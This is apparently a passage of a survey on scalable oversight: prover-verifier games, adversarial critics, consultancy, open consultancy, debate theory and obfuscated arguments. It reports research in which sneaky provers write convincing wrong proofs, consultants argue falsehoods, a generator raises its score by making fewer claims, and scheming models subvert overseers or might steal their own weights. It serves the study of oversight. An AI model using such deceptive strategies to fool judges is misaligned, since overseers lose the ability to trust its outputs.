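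The verifier's size also mattered. Results were similar when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but training became unstable at a ten-thousandth. One solution from such a run, to the problem about Shawna's father, contains repeated announcements of "useful notations" and concludes that he paid 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover became accurate but hard to read. The researchers could not rule out poor tuning in either case, but they also suggest that a very weak model may be unable to verify the solutions at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. This dependence on the gap between verifier and prover is awkward for scalable oversight, because nobody can choose how far a human judge falls behind a future model.

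### Separating the solution from the explanation

The prover in this game has to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested splitting these jobs between two models, and Kim and Lee tried it. They first trained a solver for correctness alone, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The translator is rewarded for keeping the solver's answer and for convincing the verifier, but it loses reward for convincing the verifier when the solver was wrong. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and writes convincing proofs of wrong answers.

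With Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and a Qwen2 model of 1.5 billion parameters as verifier, the solver reached 57.0% on 1,024 test problems and the translator 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. An ordinary prover-verifier game reached 22.3%, and the untrained model 9.6%. The only evidence that the translations were legible is that they looked shorter and more structured over the rounds, and they were not tested on people. Kim and Lee suggest that the ordinary game may have done badly simply because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

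Other work has measured legibility without training for it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models longer and longer opening portions of 84,396 reasoning traces, which 12 models had produced on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions. It rated a trace as more legible if the weaker models' accuracy rose more quickly. The leading open models scored relatively low on legibility, which suggests that the effect OpenAI saw on grade-school problems also appears in models trained for other purposes. But a trace that helps a weak model reach an answer may not help it spot errors, as a judge must.

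### What the sneaky prover contributes

The sneaky prover trains the verifier on mistakes aimed at the verifier's current weaknesses. A model's accidental mistakes are often easy to spot, and a verifier trained only on those can fail as soon as a prover starts to optimize against it. This happened in the plus-sign experiment to the verifier trained only with a cooperative prover.

To check whether the verifiers had become harder to fool, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against each one. Later verifiers generally took more training steps to fool, and larger verifiers took more than smaller ones. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Some attacks still beat verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute until the fifth round. When choosing the most convincing solution from a pool that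 was half wrong, the verifiers also became more likely to choose a correct one. These tests cover a few kinds of attack, and the researchers say there is no simple way to test against every possible sneaky prover.

The mistakes also became subtler. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious errors, while later ones tended to have one flaw in otherwise sound work. When GPT-4 graded small portions of each solution, the average grade rose over the rounds, but the lowest grade stayed very low. The researchers propose using such solutions to train critics, which need examples of hard-to-find errors.

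The evidence that people also found the later sneaky solutions harder to judge is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the decline in their accuracy. The same pilot provides the only human evidence on a version of the game with no sneaky role, in which the prover earns the verifier's score. Human accuracy did not change significantly over the three rounds of that version. Perhaps the sneaky role is what made the solutions legible, but the pilot is too flawed to establish that.

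Later work has kept the adversary's role but has not always trained a model to fill it. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trains agents that search for evidence and a generator that uses it, and adds noise to the evidence instead of training an adversary. In *RubricArmor* (2026), a model writes responses that satisfy a grading rubric but fail the task, and the method repairs the rubric before reinforcement learning begins.

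### Without an answer key

Each round uses the answer key to label the solutions that train the verifier and to set the sign of the prover's reward. Without the key in the reward, the prover is rewarded with just the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues ran this version, which they call iterative Goodharting, and in each round they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%. The prover's accuracy generally collapsed later in later rounds, and with some verifiers it did not collapse within 8,000 steps. That improvement still depended on the key, which sorted the prover's solutions into right and wrong to train the next verifier. With no key at all, nothing would have corrected the verifier after the first collapse.

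A model trained to be legible where answers are known might stay legible where they are not. The OpenAI team raised this possibility but trained on a single dataset and did not test it. Theory has not removed the need for ground truth either. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) works out how many examples it takes to learn a reliable checker of reasoning steps. Its simpler checkers learn from reasoning labelled as correct or incorrect, with the first faulty step marked. Its stronger ones, which never accept faulty reasoning, need a "gold standard reasoner" that supplies correct reasoning for each problem. Debate trained on a judge's verdicts needs no answer key, but then nothing outside the judge corrects the judge's errors.

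### A critic whose claim someone else checks

Many tasks have no list of right answers, but parts of an answer can still be checked, such as the dates in a biography. *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method based on this. A generator writes the text, a critic names one thing that is probably wrong with it, and an outside validator checks that one thing.

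The reasoning starts from a strict goal. Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if the text a, written for the prompt s, meets requirement c, and 0 if it doesn't. A text is fully correct only if R is 1 for every requirement, which is the same as saying that the smallest R is 1. Checking them all is expensive for a biography and impossible for a program, which may face endless different inputs. So the critic looks for the smallest one:

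max over generators, min over critics, of the average R(s, a, c).

This matches the strict goal only if the critic finds a failure whenever one exists.

The critic's prompt includes an example in which a short biography of Albert Einstein says he was born in New York City, and the expected reply gives the number of the sentence and the false claim. The validator first checks that the claim appears in that sentence, so that the critic can't be rewarded for inventing one, and then checks it against Wikipedia. Since the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If the claim were true, the generator would get 1 and the critic 0. Both models then train with the DPO loss on pairs of their own outputs, one rewarded and one not. Unlike the critic in the games of Kenton and colleagues, this critic gets no reward for a false accusation, however persuasive, unless the validator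 makes a mistake.

Wu and colleagues trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on 50 others, measuring the share of factual claims that Wikipedia supports. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, RLAC raised the share from 0.653 to 0.889. Checking every claim reached 0.867 but took 438,949 validator calls, compared with 76,800 for RLAC. Training on a fixed reward model reached 0.723. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the averages over three random seeds were 0.831 for RLAC and 0.793 for checking every claim.

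The method depends on the validator's verdicts and on training the critic. When the researchers replaced the verdicts with random ones, the smaller model's score fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.607. When they froze the critic and trained only the generator, the score was 0.825, a little above the full method's 0.817 in the same comparison. But the generator reached this score by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 with a trained critic and 19.6 before training. A generator can avoid accusations by making fewer claims, and this can raise a score based on the share of claims that are true.

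The gains on code were smaller. The dataset had no reference programs, so the researchers had a model write them and kept those that passed the dataset's own tests. The critic proposes an input, and the generator fails if its program's output differs from the reference program's. RLAC raised one base model's average score across several benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2, and its instruction-tuned version's from 55.1 to 56.6. Using the dataset's existing tests as the reward gave 52.3 and 55.9, with roughly 22,000 training problems compared with about 2,000 for RLAC. Neither experiment tested whether people found the output easier to check, so RLAC provides evidence about accuracy and how much checking training requires, but little evidence about legibility.

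The results are mixed when the reward has no ground-truth labels. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) ran RLAC as a baseline on social judgments such as what a speaker feels or intends. Compared with the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, it gained 1.50 points on intentions, 2.29 on sentiment and 10.55 on following a user's preferences, and lost 1.15 on humour. A fixed rubric with no adversary gained 11.73 on preferences. Ong and colleagues did better with a method that compares candidate answers in pairs, which gained between 3.23 and 30.66 points on the four tests. For each pair, a frozen copy of the model writes down evidence that would favour one answer over the other, such as a tone of voice that contradicts the words, and then checks whether the evidence is present.

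## Consultancy, where one model argues for one answer

In consultancy, the reward depends only on the judge's confidence, not on an answer key or an outside validator. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. The main difference is that in consultancy, a coin toss decides which answer the model defends.

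### The protocol, turn by turn

Under the rules of Michael and colleagues, the judge in a session on the weaving mill would first read the question and the two candidate years and write down a probability for each. A coin toss decides whether the consultant argues for 1931 or 1934, and the consultant writes an opening argument of up to 1,500 characters. Up to 500 of those characters may be quoted exactly from the company history, and the software highlights these quotations so that the judge knows they are genuine. The judge replies with questions or comments and a new probability, which the consultant can see. The two take turns until the judge decides to stop, and the judge's last probability is the verdict.

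The judge can only reach evidence that the consultant has left out by asking questions. If the judge asks whether anyone worked at the mill after March 1931, a consultant assigned the answer 1931 can't fake a quotation, but it can change the subject or claim that the book has nothing more on the matter. Michael and colleagues examined the wrong verdicts from sessions with human consultants and found that in about half of them, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

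Later experiments changed the format. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) fixed the length at three rounds and limited each of the consultant's arguments to 300 words. It also replaced the coin toss by running every question twice, once for each answer, so that the consultant argued for the correct answer in exactly half the sessions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) removed the judge's questions, so the consultant made two speeches, the second adding support for the first. It also trained a consultant, rewarding each speech according to how confident the judge was likely to be in the assigned answer at the end of the session.

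### What judge accuracy measures

Three rates determine how often the judge is right. Let q be the share of cases in which the consultant defends the correct answer, a the rate at which the judge accepts correct advocacy, and b the rate at which it accepts incorrect advocacy. The judge is right when it accepts a correct consultant, which happens in q·a of all cases, and when it rejects an incorrect one, which happens in (1 − q)(1 − b) of them. So

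judge accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)(1 − b).

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the consultant's arguments, whether they are correct or not. If a coin toss decides which side the consultant argues, the judge's accuracy is 0.45 + 0.05, or 50%, which is no better than guessing. If the judge still accepts 90% of correct arguments but only 60% of incorrect ones, accuracy rises to 0.45 + 0.20, or 65%. With a consultant that is right 80% of the time, the same judge's accuracy is 0.72 + 0.08, or 80%.

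| q | a | b | Judge accuracy | Accuracy of believing the consultant every time | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 65% | 50% | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 80% | 80% | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 87.5% | 95% | 0.3 |

The rise from 65% to 80% comes entirely from the consultant, since the judge is no better than before at telling good arguments from bad. A judge that believed everything would also have reached 80%, because in a hundred cases this judge rejects eight wrong answers and eight right ones. When the consultant is right 95% of the time, the judge rejects more right answers than wrong ones, so believing everything would be more accurate.

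The formula fits the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran with GPT-4 as the consultant. Judges reached the right verdict in 74% of sessions with an honest consultant and 87% with a dishonest one, so a was 0.74 and b was 0.13. With q at 0.5, the formula gives an accuracy of 80.5%, and the measured accuracy was 80%.

The difference a − b is the consultant's incentive to defend the truth. If the consultant earns 1 when the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise, it earns a on average for a correct answer and b for an incorrect one. When a coin toss assigns the answer, judge accuracy is 0.5 + (a − b)/2, so it rises with the incentive. For any other value of q, the incentive alone doesn't determine accuracy. The last three rows of the table have the same incentive but very different accuracies.

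An assigned consultant can't act on this incentive, because it doesn't choose its side. Its average reward is (a + b)/2. If it always persuaded the judge, a and b would both be 1 and the judge would be right half the time. Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, and they added this case as a data point when they fitted a line to their results.

A judge that is too easily persuaded limits accuracy even before any training. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, their judge, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. Because the consultant is assigned the correct and incorrect answers equally often, the rates at which the judge accepts correct and incorrect arguments must add up to 144%. Even if the judge accepted every correct argument, it would still accept 44% of the incorrect ones, so its accuracy could not exceed 78%. The researchers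 fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from earlier experiments to make its probabilities match an even split.

They also tried giving the judge both cases. In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears one consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers average the results. If the judge ends one session giving 1934 a probability of 0.9 and the other giving 1931 a probability of 0.6 (so 0.4 for 1934), the average for 1934 is 0.65, and the verdict is right even though the judge believed both consultants. In double consultancy, the judge reads both sets of speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's, so there is no rebuttal. Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, which suggests that debate's advantage comes more from hearing both sides than from rebuttal.

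### Letting the consultant choose

If a − b is positive, a consultant that can choose its side has an incentive to choose the correct one. In *Open consultancy*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Fabien Roger (2024) argued for letting the model choose, rather than assigning it a side, even when it may be scheming. A scheming model hides its aims and tries to subvert its overseers. Roger argued that if the truth is easier to argue for, training will push even a scheming model towards it, because arguing for falsehoods earns less reward.

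In Roger's method, the model picks an answer during training and writes a justification. The judge reads both and estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and that estimate is the reward. For a new question of the same kind, the user asks the trained model which answer it would defend and accepts it without consulting the judge. In ordinary consultancy, the model must still defend a randomly assigned answer to each new question, and the judge must still give a verdict. Roger's method therefore depends on how often the trained model picks the correct answer (proposer accuracy), and judge accuracy matters only through its effect on training.

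For a given question, let c_c be how convincing the judge finds the model's best argument for the correct answer, and c_i the same for the incorrect one. An open consultant that knows both numbers will choose the correct answer if and only if c_c > c_i. Suppose the correct answer is 1934, and the judge gives it a probability of 0.9 after hearing the case for it, but gives the incorrect answer, 1931, a probability of 0.6 after hearing the case for that. In ordinary consultancy, a judge that accepts anything above 50% believes whichever case it hears, so it is right half the time. An open consultant defends 1934 because it earns 0.9 for doing so and only 0.6 for defending 1931. Open consultancy can therefore succeed even when the judge is far too trusting, as long as the judge finds the case for the correct answer more convincing.

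When the two numbers are equal, a scheming model can choose the wrong answer without penalty, so open consultancy will be wrong every time. Ordinary consultancy would be right half the time. Roger doesn't consider this much of an advantage, because anyone who knew that the judge had no signal on a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

The condition has to hold for each question, because it can hold on average and still fail on some questions. Suppose that on eight of ten questions, the judge accepts the correct case 95% of the time and the incorrect one 50% of the time. On the other two, it accepts the correct case 70% of the time and the incorrect one always. Overall, a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, the same as in the table. But a consultant that has learned which case the judge is more likely to accept on each question will argue for the correct answer on eight questions and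 the incorrect answer on two, and the judge will accept both incorrect answers.

A judge trained against an open consultant would learn that the consultant is usually right and would eventually believe everything it proposed. Both a and b would then be 1, and the incentive would disappear. Roger therefore wants the judge to score each justification as if the side had been chosen at random. To teach this, he would train the judge on similar questions with known answers, using a consultant whose sides are assigned at random.

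### How a lone advocate could beat two

Roger also argued that open consultancy can do better than debate, and gave three toy models in which it does. In the first, the judge's reactions are mostly noise. The convincingness of the correct argument is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ε and standard deviation σ, and that of the incorrect argument from one with mean −ε and the same σ, where ε is much smaller than σ. The model can't predict the noise, and hearing the two arguments together doesn't change how convincing either one is. The correct side then wins a debate with probability Φ(√2·ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is about 56% if ε is a tenth of σ. The open consultant only has to know which side is more convincing on average, and this is always the correct one. But at this level of noise, training would need to average hundreds of verdicts to reveal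 the difference reliably.

In the second model, the advocates support their answers with quotations from a large collection of texts. The advocates don't know that the judge reads only Spanish and understands, say, 2% of the quotations. A Spanish quotation for the correct side makes the judge certain, while any other quotation leaves it at 50%. A debate then produces the right verdict about 51% of the time. An open consultant that doesn't know which quotations the judge can read will always defend the correct answer, because this earns it slightly more on average.

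The third model involves reasoning before taking a position. Suppose only a long computation can settle whether a mathematical statement is true, and nobody can guess the result in advance. A debater or an assigned consultant that does the computation honestly will find that the result supports the other side half the time. An open consultant can do the computation first and then defend the result. Roger calls this version "CoT-before" open consultancy because the chain of thought comes before the answer.

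The first two models work because the trained model's choice averages out the judge's errors, while a debate verdict depends on the judge's reaction to that one debate. Roger notes that debate can have the same benefit if a model learns to predict how debates turn out and its prediction replaces the debate, which he calls distilled debate. He also suggests showing a debate judge an open consultant's reasoning as additional evidence.

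Open consultancy is close to ordinary RLHF, because when a question calls for justification, the reward model gives high scores largely to responses it finds convincing. According to Roger, the two differ because the reward model usually rewards other qualities too, and it may have learned the right answers to many questions in its own training. A judge supervising a model on questions that people cannot answer would not have that knowledge.

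### The dispute over open consultancy

A researcher who had worked on the consultancy and debate experiments replied to Roger's post that the even split was there for comparison, not for answering real questions. If an RLHF-trained model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it without supervising anything, while a debate between two assigned answers doesn't give the judge that advantage. When the baseline is 50%, any improvement must come from the protocol. An effect is also easier to detect, and human judges may find it easier to keep their probabilities calibrated.

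According to the same reply, Roger's idea applies to debate as well as consultancy. A debater could also reason before choosing its answer. When researchers train models by debate, the reward for winning can influence which answer a model chooses, so a debater would learn to propose the answer it expects to defend best. The fair comparison would then be between open consultancy and open debate.

Roger accepted most of this. He said he hadn't considered debate as a source of reward for the choice of answer, and agreed that it would then share the benefits of open consultancy. He also accepted the even split as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to make debate work. But he thought a paper about how to use untrusted experts should compare debate with the best alternative. He did not accept that reasoning first would transfer easily to debate, because a debater assigned the wrong answer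 can't generate chains of thought until one happens to support that answer. It would have to add a justification written to support it. For some tasks, he expected the open consultant's honest reasoning to be much stronger evidence than such a justification, which would make "debate" an odd name for the result.

Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 experiments on persuasive debaters, objected more fundamentally that Roger treats convincingness as a property of the argument alone, when it also depends on the protocol and the judge. Khan says he can write plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who hears only one of them might accept it. In a debate, the judge hears both and has to choose, so the probabilities the judge gives the two sides must add up to 1, whereas the probabilities from two separate consultancies can both be high. So even if the correct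 side wins a debate, c_c may not exceed c_i in consultancy.

Suppose that each of the √3 arguments, heard alone, persuades the judge 90% of the time. The incentive a − b is then zero, and training an open consultant on this judge's verdicts teaches it nothing about √3. If the judge can follow the opponent's refutation in a debate, the correct side might win 95% of the time, for an incentive of 0.9. The same model would then have a strong reason to be honest in debate but none in open consultancy. Khan also objected that the noise model leaves out the comparison between the arguments, which he saw as the whole point of debate. He thought open consultancy was a better baseline for AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are scheming, where the overseer's problem is deception and a limited budget for checking more than a lack of expertise.

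Roger conceded that open consultancy would probably do worse than debate with very capable models, largely because interaction between arguments matters. He considered it an empirical question when this interaction starts to matter, and on which tasks. He also acknowledged that he might have overstated open consultancy's advantage over ordinary consultancy, and the post now says that it is "usually" the better method instead of "always". But he maintained that overseers should be able to recognise the kinds of question on which their judge has no signal.

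Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy, trained by reinforcement learning, would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories used as a hidden-text task. For GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, he gave the CoT-before version a 50% chance. Kenton and colleagues didn't test these predictions in 2024, because they trained no consultants. They kept only the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly, and found that judges were about as easily convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. Roger said in the discussion of these results that he wasn't surprised, because he saw open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes. The researchers replied that they cared about the judge's verdict because it is the feedback a consultant would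 get in training.

Roger most wanted an experiment that would train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and test whether it ends up defending answers it believes are wrong because they are easier to argue for. A stricter version would also give the consultant a small bonus for bad answers. If it still chose the truth, its honesty would be due to pressure from the judge's verdicts and not to luck.

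### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring that pressure directly. Their agent score difference (ASD) compares what a model would earn for arguing the true answer with what it would earn for arguing the false one:

ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

Here p_T is the judge's probability for the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p_F is the judge's probability for the false answer after a model has argued for that one. If p_T is 0.8 and p_F is 0.6, the ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs and needn't add up to 1. They do so only when identical debaters speak simultaneously, because then the judge reads the same transcript in both cases. For that form of debate, ASD is equivalent to a measure of the judge's score.

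Their argument against judge accuracy uses an invented protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which side to argue on a sample of grade-school math problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore get high judge accuracy, although it provides no oversight. Its ASD is zero, because the judge believes a lie as readily as the truth.

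Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues criticise both forms of consultancy as baselines. They argue that if debate beats random-assignment consultancy, this shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time, which doesn't help anyone choose between debate and a third protocol. Results for open consultancy depend heavily on how often current models choose to argue for the correct answer, and future models may behave differently. ASD avoids both problems because it makes no assumption about how often the model defends the correct answer. It also allows comparison with a judge that decides alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise compares debate with both consultancy and evaluation of the answer alone.

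When they do need to estimate how often a model will defend the truth, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues derive it from the incentive:

q = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β)),

where β measures how weakly the model responds to reward. With an ASD of 0.29 and β = 1, the model defends the truth 57% of the time. With β = 0.1, which describes a model that pursues reward much more keenly, it does so 95% of the time. The value of q in the accuracy formula then depends on the protocol itself, and no longer on a coin toss or the habits of today's models.

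They tested the measure on 100 grade-school word problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The advocates were Claude and DeepSeek models, and some of the Claude models had a calculator that the judge lacked. They used a variant of ASD based on squared errors, which they simplify to 2(p_T − p_F). This is twice the gap between a and b, with probabilities in place of acceptance rates, and its maximum is 2.

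| Protocol | ASD |
|---|---|
| The judge decides alone | 1.24 |
| The judge reads one argument and asks nothing | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

The single argument without questions, which stands for RLHF, gave the model no more reason to be truthful than the judge's unaided opinion did. Consultancy did far worse, so these judges would have given a better training signal by ignoring the consultant. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself makes the judge easier to manipulate. The instructions may also have contributed. The consultant was told that its sole goal was to convince the judge, and that it didn't matter whether its answer or its arguments were correct. The model that wrote the single argument received the debaters' prompt, which did not include this. Debate scored only slightly higher than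 the judge alone, on problems that the judge could often solve by itself.

ASD also relies on models that lie when told to. The experiment compares the rewards for simulated honesty and simulated deception, so a model that argues badly for false answers will make any protocol look safer than it is. GPT-4 was worse at this than people in Michael and colleagues' experiments, where judges caught it defending a wrong answer 87% of the time but caught human consultants doing so only 60% of the time. A high average ASD also doesn't rule out individual questions on which lying earns more reward than honesty. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work report the worst ASD a protocol produces, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could be enough for a highly capable model to steal its own weights.

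## The theoretical case for debate

The theoretical case for debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this holds at every turn, any false statement leaves the opponent with a winning reply. A debater who opens with a false answer then loses to a good opponent, and so does one who defends a true answer with a false statement. The only safe strategy is to say true things and back them up. Irving and colleagues hope that at every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on alone), both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that training a model against itself would come close to such an equilibrium, and that the trained model would be about as capable as one trained without safety measures.

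If the claim holds, a short debate can also replace a long argument. In one of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, weather, cost and much else. The judge hears only one line of argument, but if each debater always picks the strongest reply available, its outcome is evidence about all the others. Similarly, an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is better from the final score, without understanding the moves.

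### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues make the argument precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, H, that reads a question q and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. "Fast" means that H runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

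| Who speaks | When the answer is yes | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) = 1 | P: the judge can solve them alone |
| One advocate, who submits a proof x | Some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP: a short proof exists that the judge can check |
| Alice states x and Bob replies y | Some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| Alice and Bob alternate for many turns | Some x₀ exists such that for every x₁ there is some x₂, and so on, that gives H = 1 | PSPACE: a computer with limited memory can solve them, however long it takes |

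Whether 8,051 is composite is a question in NP. Finding a factor takes a search, but an advocate can name 83, and the judge can confirm it with one division. A claim that something doesn't exist is harder to prove this way. If Alice says that no reply to her chess move saves her opponent, Bob, a full proof would have to deal with every reply. In a debate, Bob will name a saving reply if there is one, so the judge can settle a statement about "every y" after hearing only one y.

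Longer debates repeat the pattern. A standard theorem shows that any problem in PSPACE can be written in the form in the last row of the table, which ends with a fast check and is already a debate. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, and the result of running a deterministic simulation for an exponential number of steps. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real models to solve all such problems. They use it to argue that the judge's weakness need not limit what the debaters can learn.

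A judge who can ask a single advocate random questions can check answers to problems beyond NP. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that such interactive proofs, like debate, cover all of PSPACE. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that his result needs a computation with an exact mathematical definition. A second debater can still help when some steps consult a black box, such as a person's judgement of whether a contract clause is fair, because Shamir's result fails there and the debate result still holds.

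### A dispute narrowed to one number

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a dispute over how many primes lie below a large number. In a small version of this dispute, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice must split her total between the two halves of the range. She says four primes lie from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure, which should be two.
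2. Alice splits her three into two from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
3. She splits that into one from 8 to 9 and one from 10 to 11. Bob disputes the first.
4. She says that 8 is not prime and 9 is. Bob disputes 9.

The judge checks that Alice's figures add up at each step, then tests whether 9 is prime. It is 3 × 3, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime anywhere, but because her figures had to add up, the count for at least one half would have been wrong in every round. Each round halves the range, so a dispute over the number of primes below a billion takes about thirty rounds and ends with a test of one number.

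### Best play and a sound judge

The argument assumes that both debaters play as well as possible, that the judge decides the last step correctly, and that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false claim.

No practical system plays perfectly, and Irving and colleagues only hoped that debaters close to the best strategy would stay honest. They also describe how training might cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. A debater that is much stronger than its opponent might lie in ways the opponent can't refute. Using the same model on both sides removes most of that gap, although speaking first or last may still be an advantage. If only winning counts, a debater that expects to lose has a reason to gamble on a misleading statement.

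The judge may be unreliable for several reasons. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Bob's refutation may then depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, or identifying the kinds of question on which judges can't be trusted. The debate may also end at a step that uses terms the judge doesn't know. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the judge is told that free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. The judge has to decide whether it follows that the free functor is unique, without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they leave open whether people can do it reliably.

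Debate also has difficulty with evidence that has to be added up. A strong case may consist of many weak clues, but a debate follows one line of argument and may end with just one clue refuted. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the debater who offered it overstated it.

### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption that an honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument has caused the most trouble for the theory. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in *Debate update*, a 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into subclaims so that both debaters know one subclaim is false, but neither can tell which. Barnes and Christiano called such arguments obfuscated.

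Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test, which tells him almost certainly that the number is composite but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has to pick the range where she is wrong, which means factoring the number. This is so hard that RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on its difficulty. If he picks another range, Alice's claim about it is true and she can defend it honestly to the end.

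In the dispute over primes below 16, Bob could count the primes in each half. The 2018 theory gives him unlimited computing power, so he could also factor the 600-digit number, but real models have limited computing power. If Bob can only guess which of ten subclaims is flawed in each of three rounds, he guesses right all three times in about one debate in a thousand. In the others, the judge rewards a false answer.

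The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he claims there is a flaw somewhere, because if the number really were prime, an honest Alice could offer the same ten subclaims and a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments on debate, which suggests that training might produce them.

### Writing out every step

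Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 reply from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids hard subclaims by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps a person could check. Bob then names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is doubly efficient because an honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. If following the instructions takes T steps, Alice's work grows only slightly faster than T, while the number of human judgements stays fixed. An honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

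This rules out the obfuscated argument about the 600-digit number, because Alice would have to write out a division for every possible factor. It also rules out any honest argument that is too long to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a legal contract. A rater could supply the training signal by reading a few sentences of the contract, but only if the model could also have produced a full justification that people would accept if they read all of it.

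They also deal with a problem that the 2018 paper left open. When some steps are uncertain, such as whether a rater would consider a study flawed, a dishonest Alice could choose a plausible outcome at each step and still arrive at a very unlikely conclusion. In the 2023 protocol, she states a probability for each step, and separate copies of the two debaters each supply a random number. The part of the sum after the decimal point decides the outcome, so neither side controls it. If Bob objects to a probability, the judge tests it on people. In their example, a model is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and Alice says there is a 75% chance that a rater would find a serious flaw in a study. If Bob objects, several raters assess the study, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 75%.

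For uncertain steps, the theorem assumes a limit on how sensitive the answer is to small errors. If the probability of each human judgement changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may change by at most K points. The number of judgements the judge needs then grows with K², and the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, a rate that repeated debates can raise. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge would need about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one objection. The theorem shows that this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it doesn't show that collecting so many samples would be practical.

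The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and the theory defines a correct answer by those judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are wrong about some questions.

### Betting on where the flaw is

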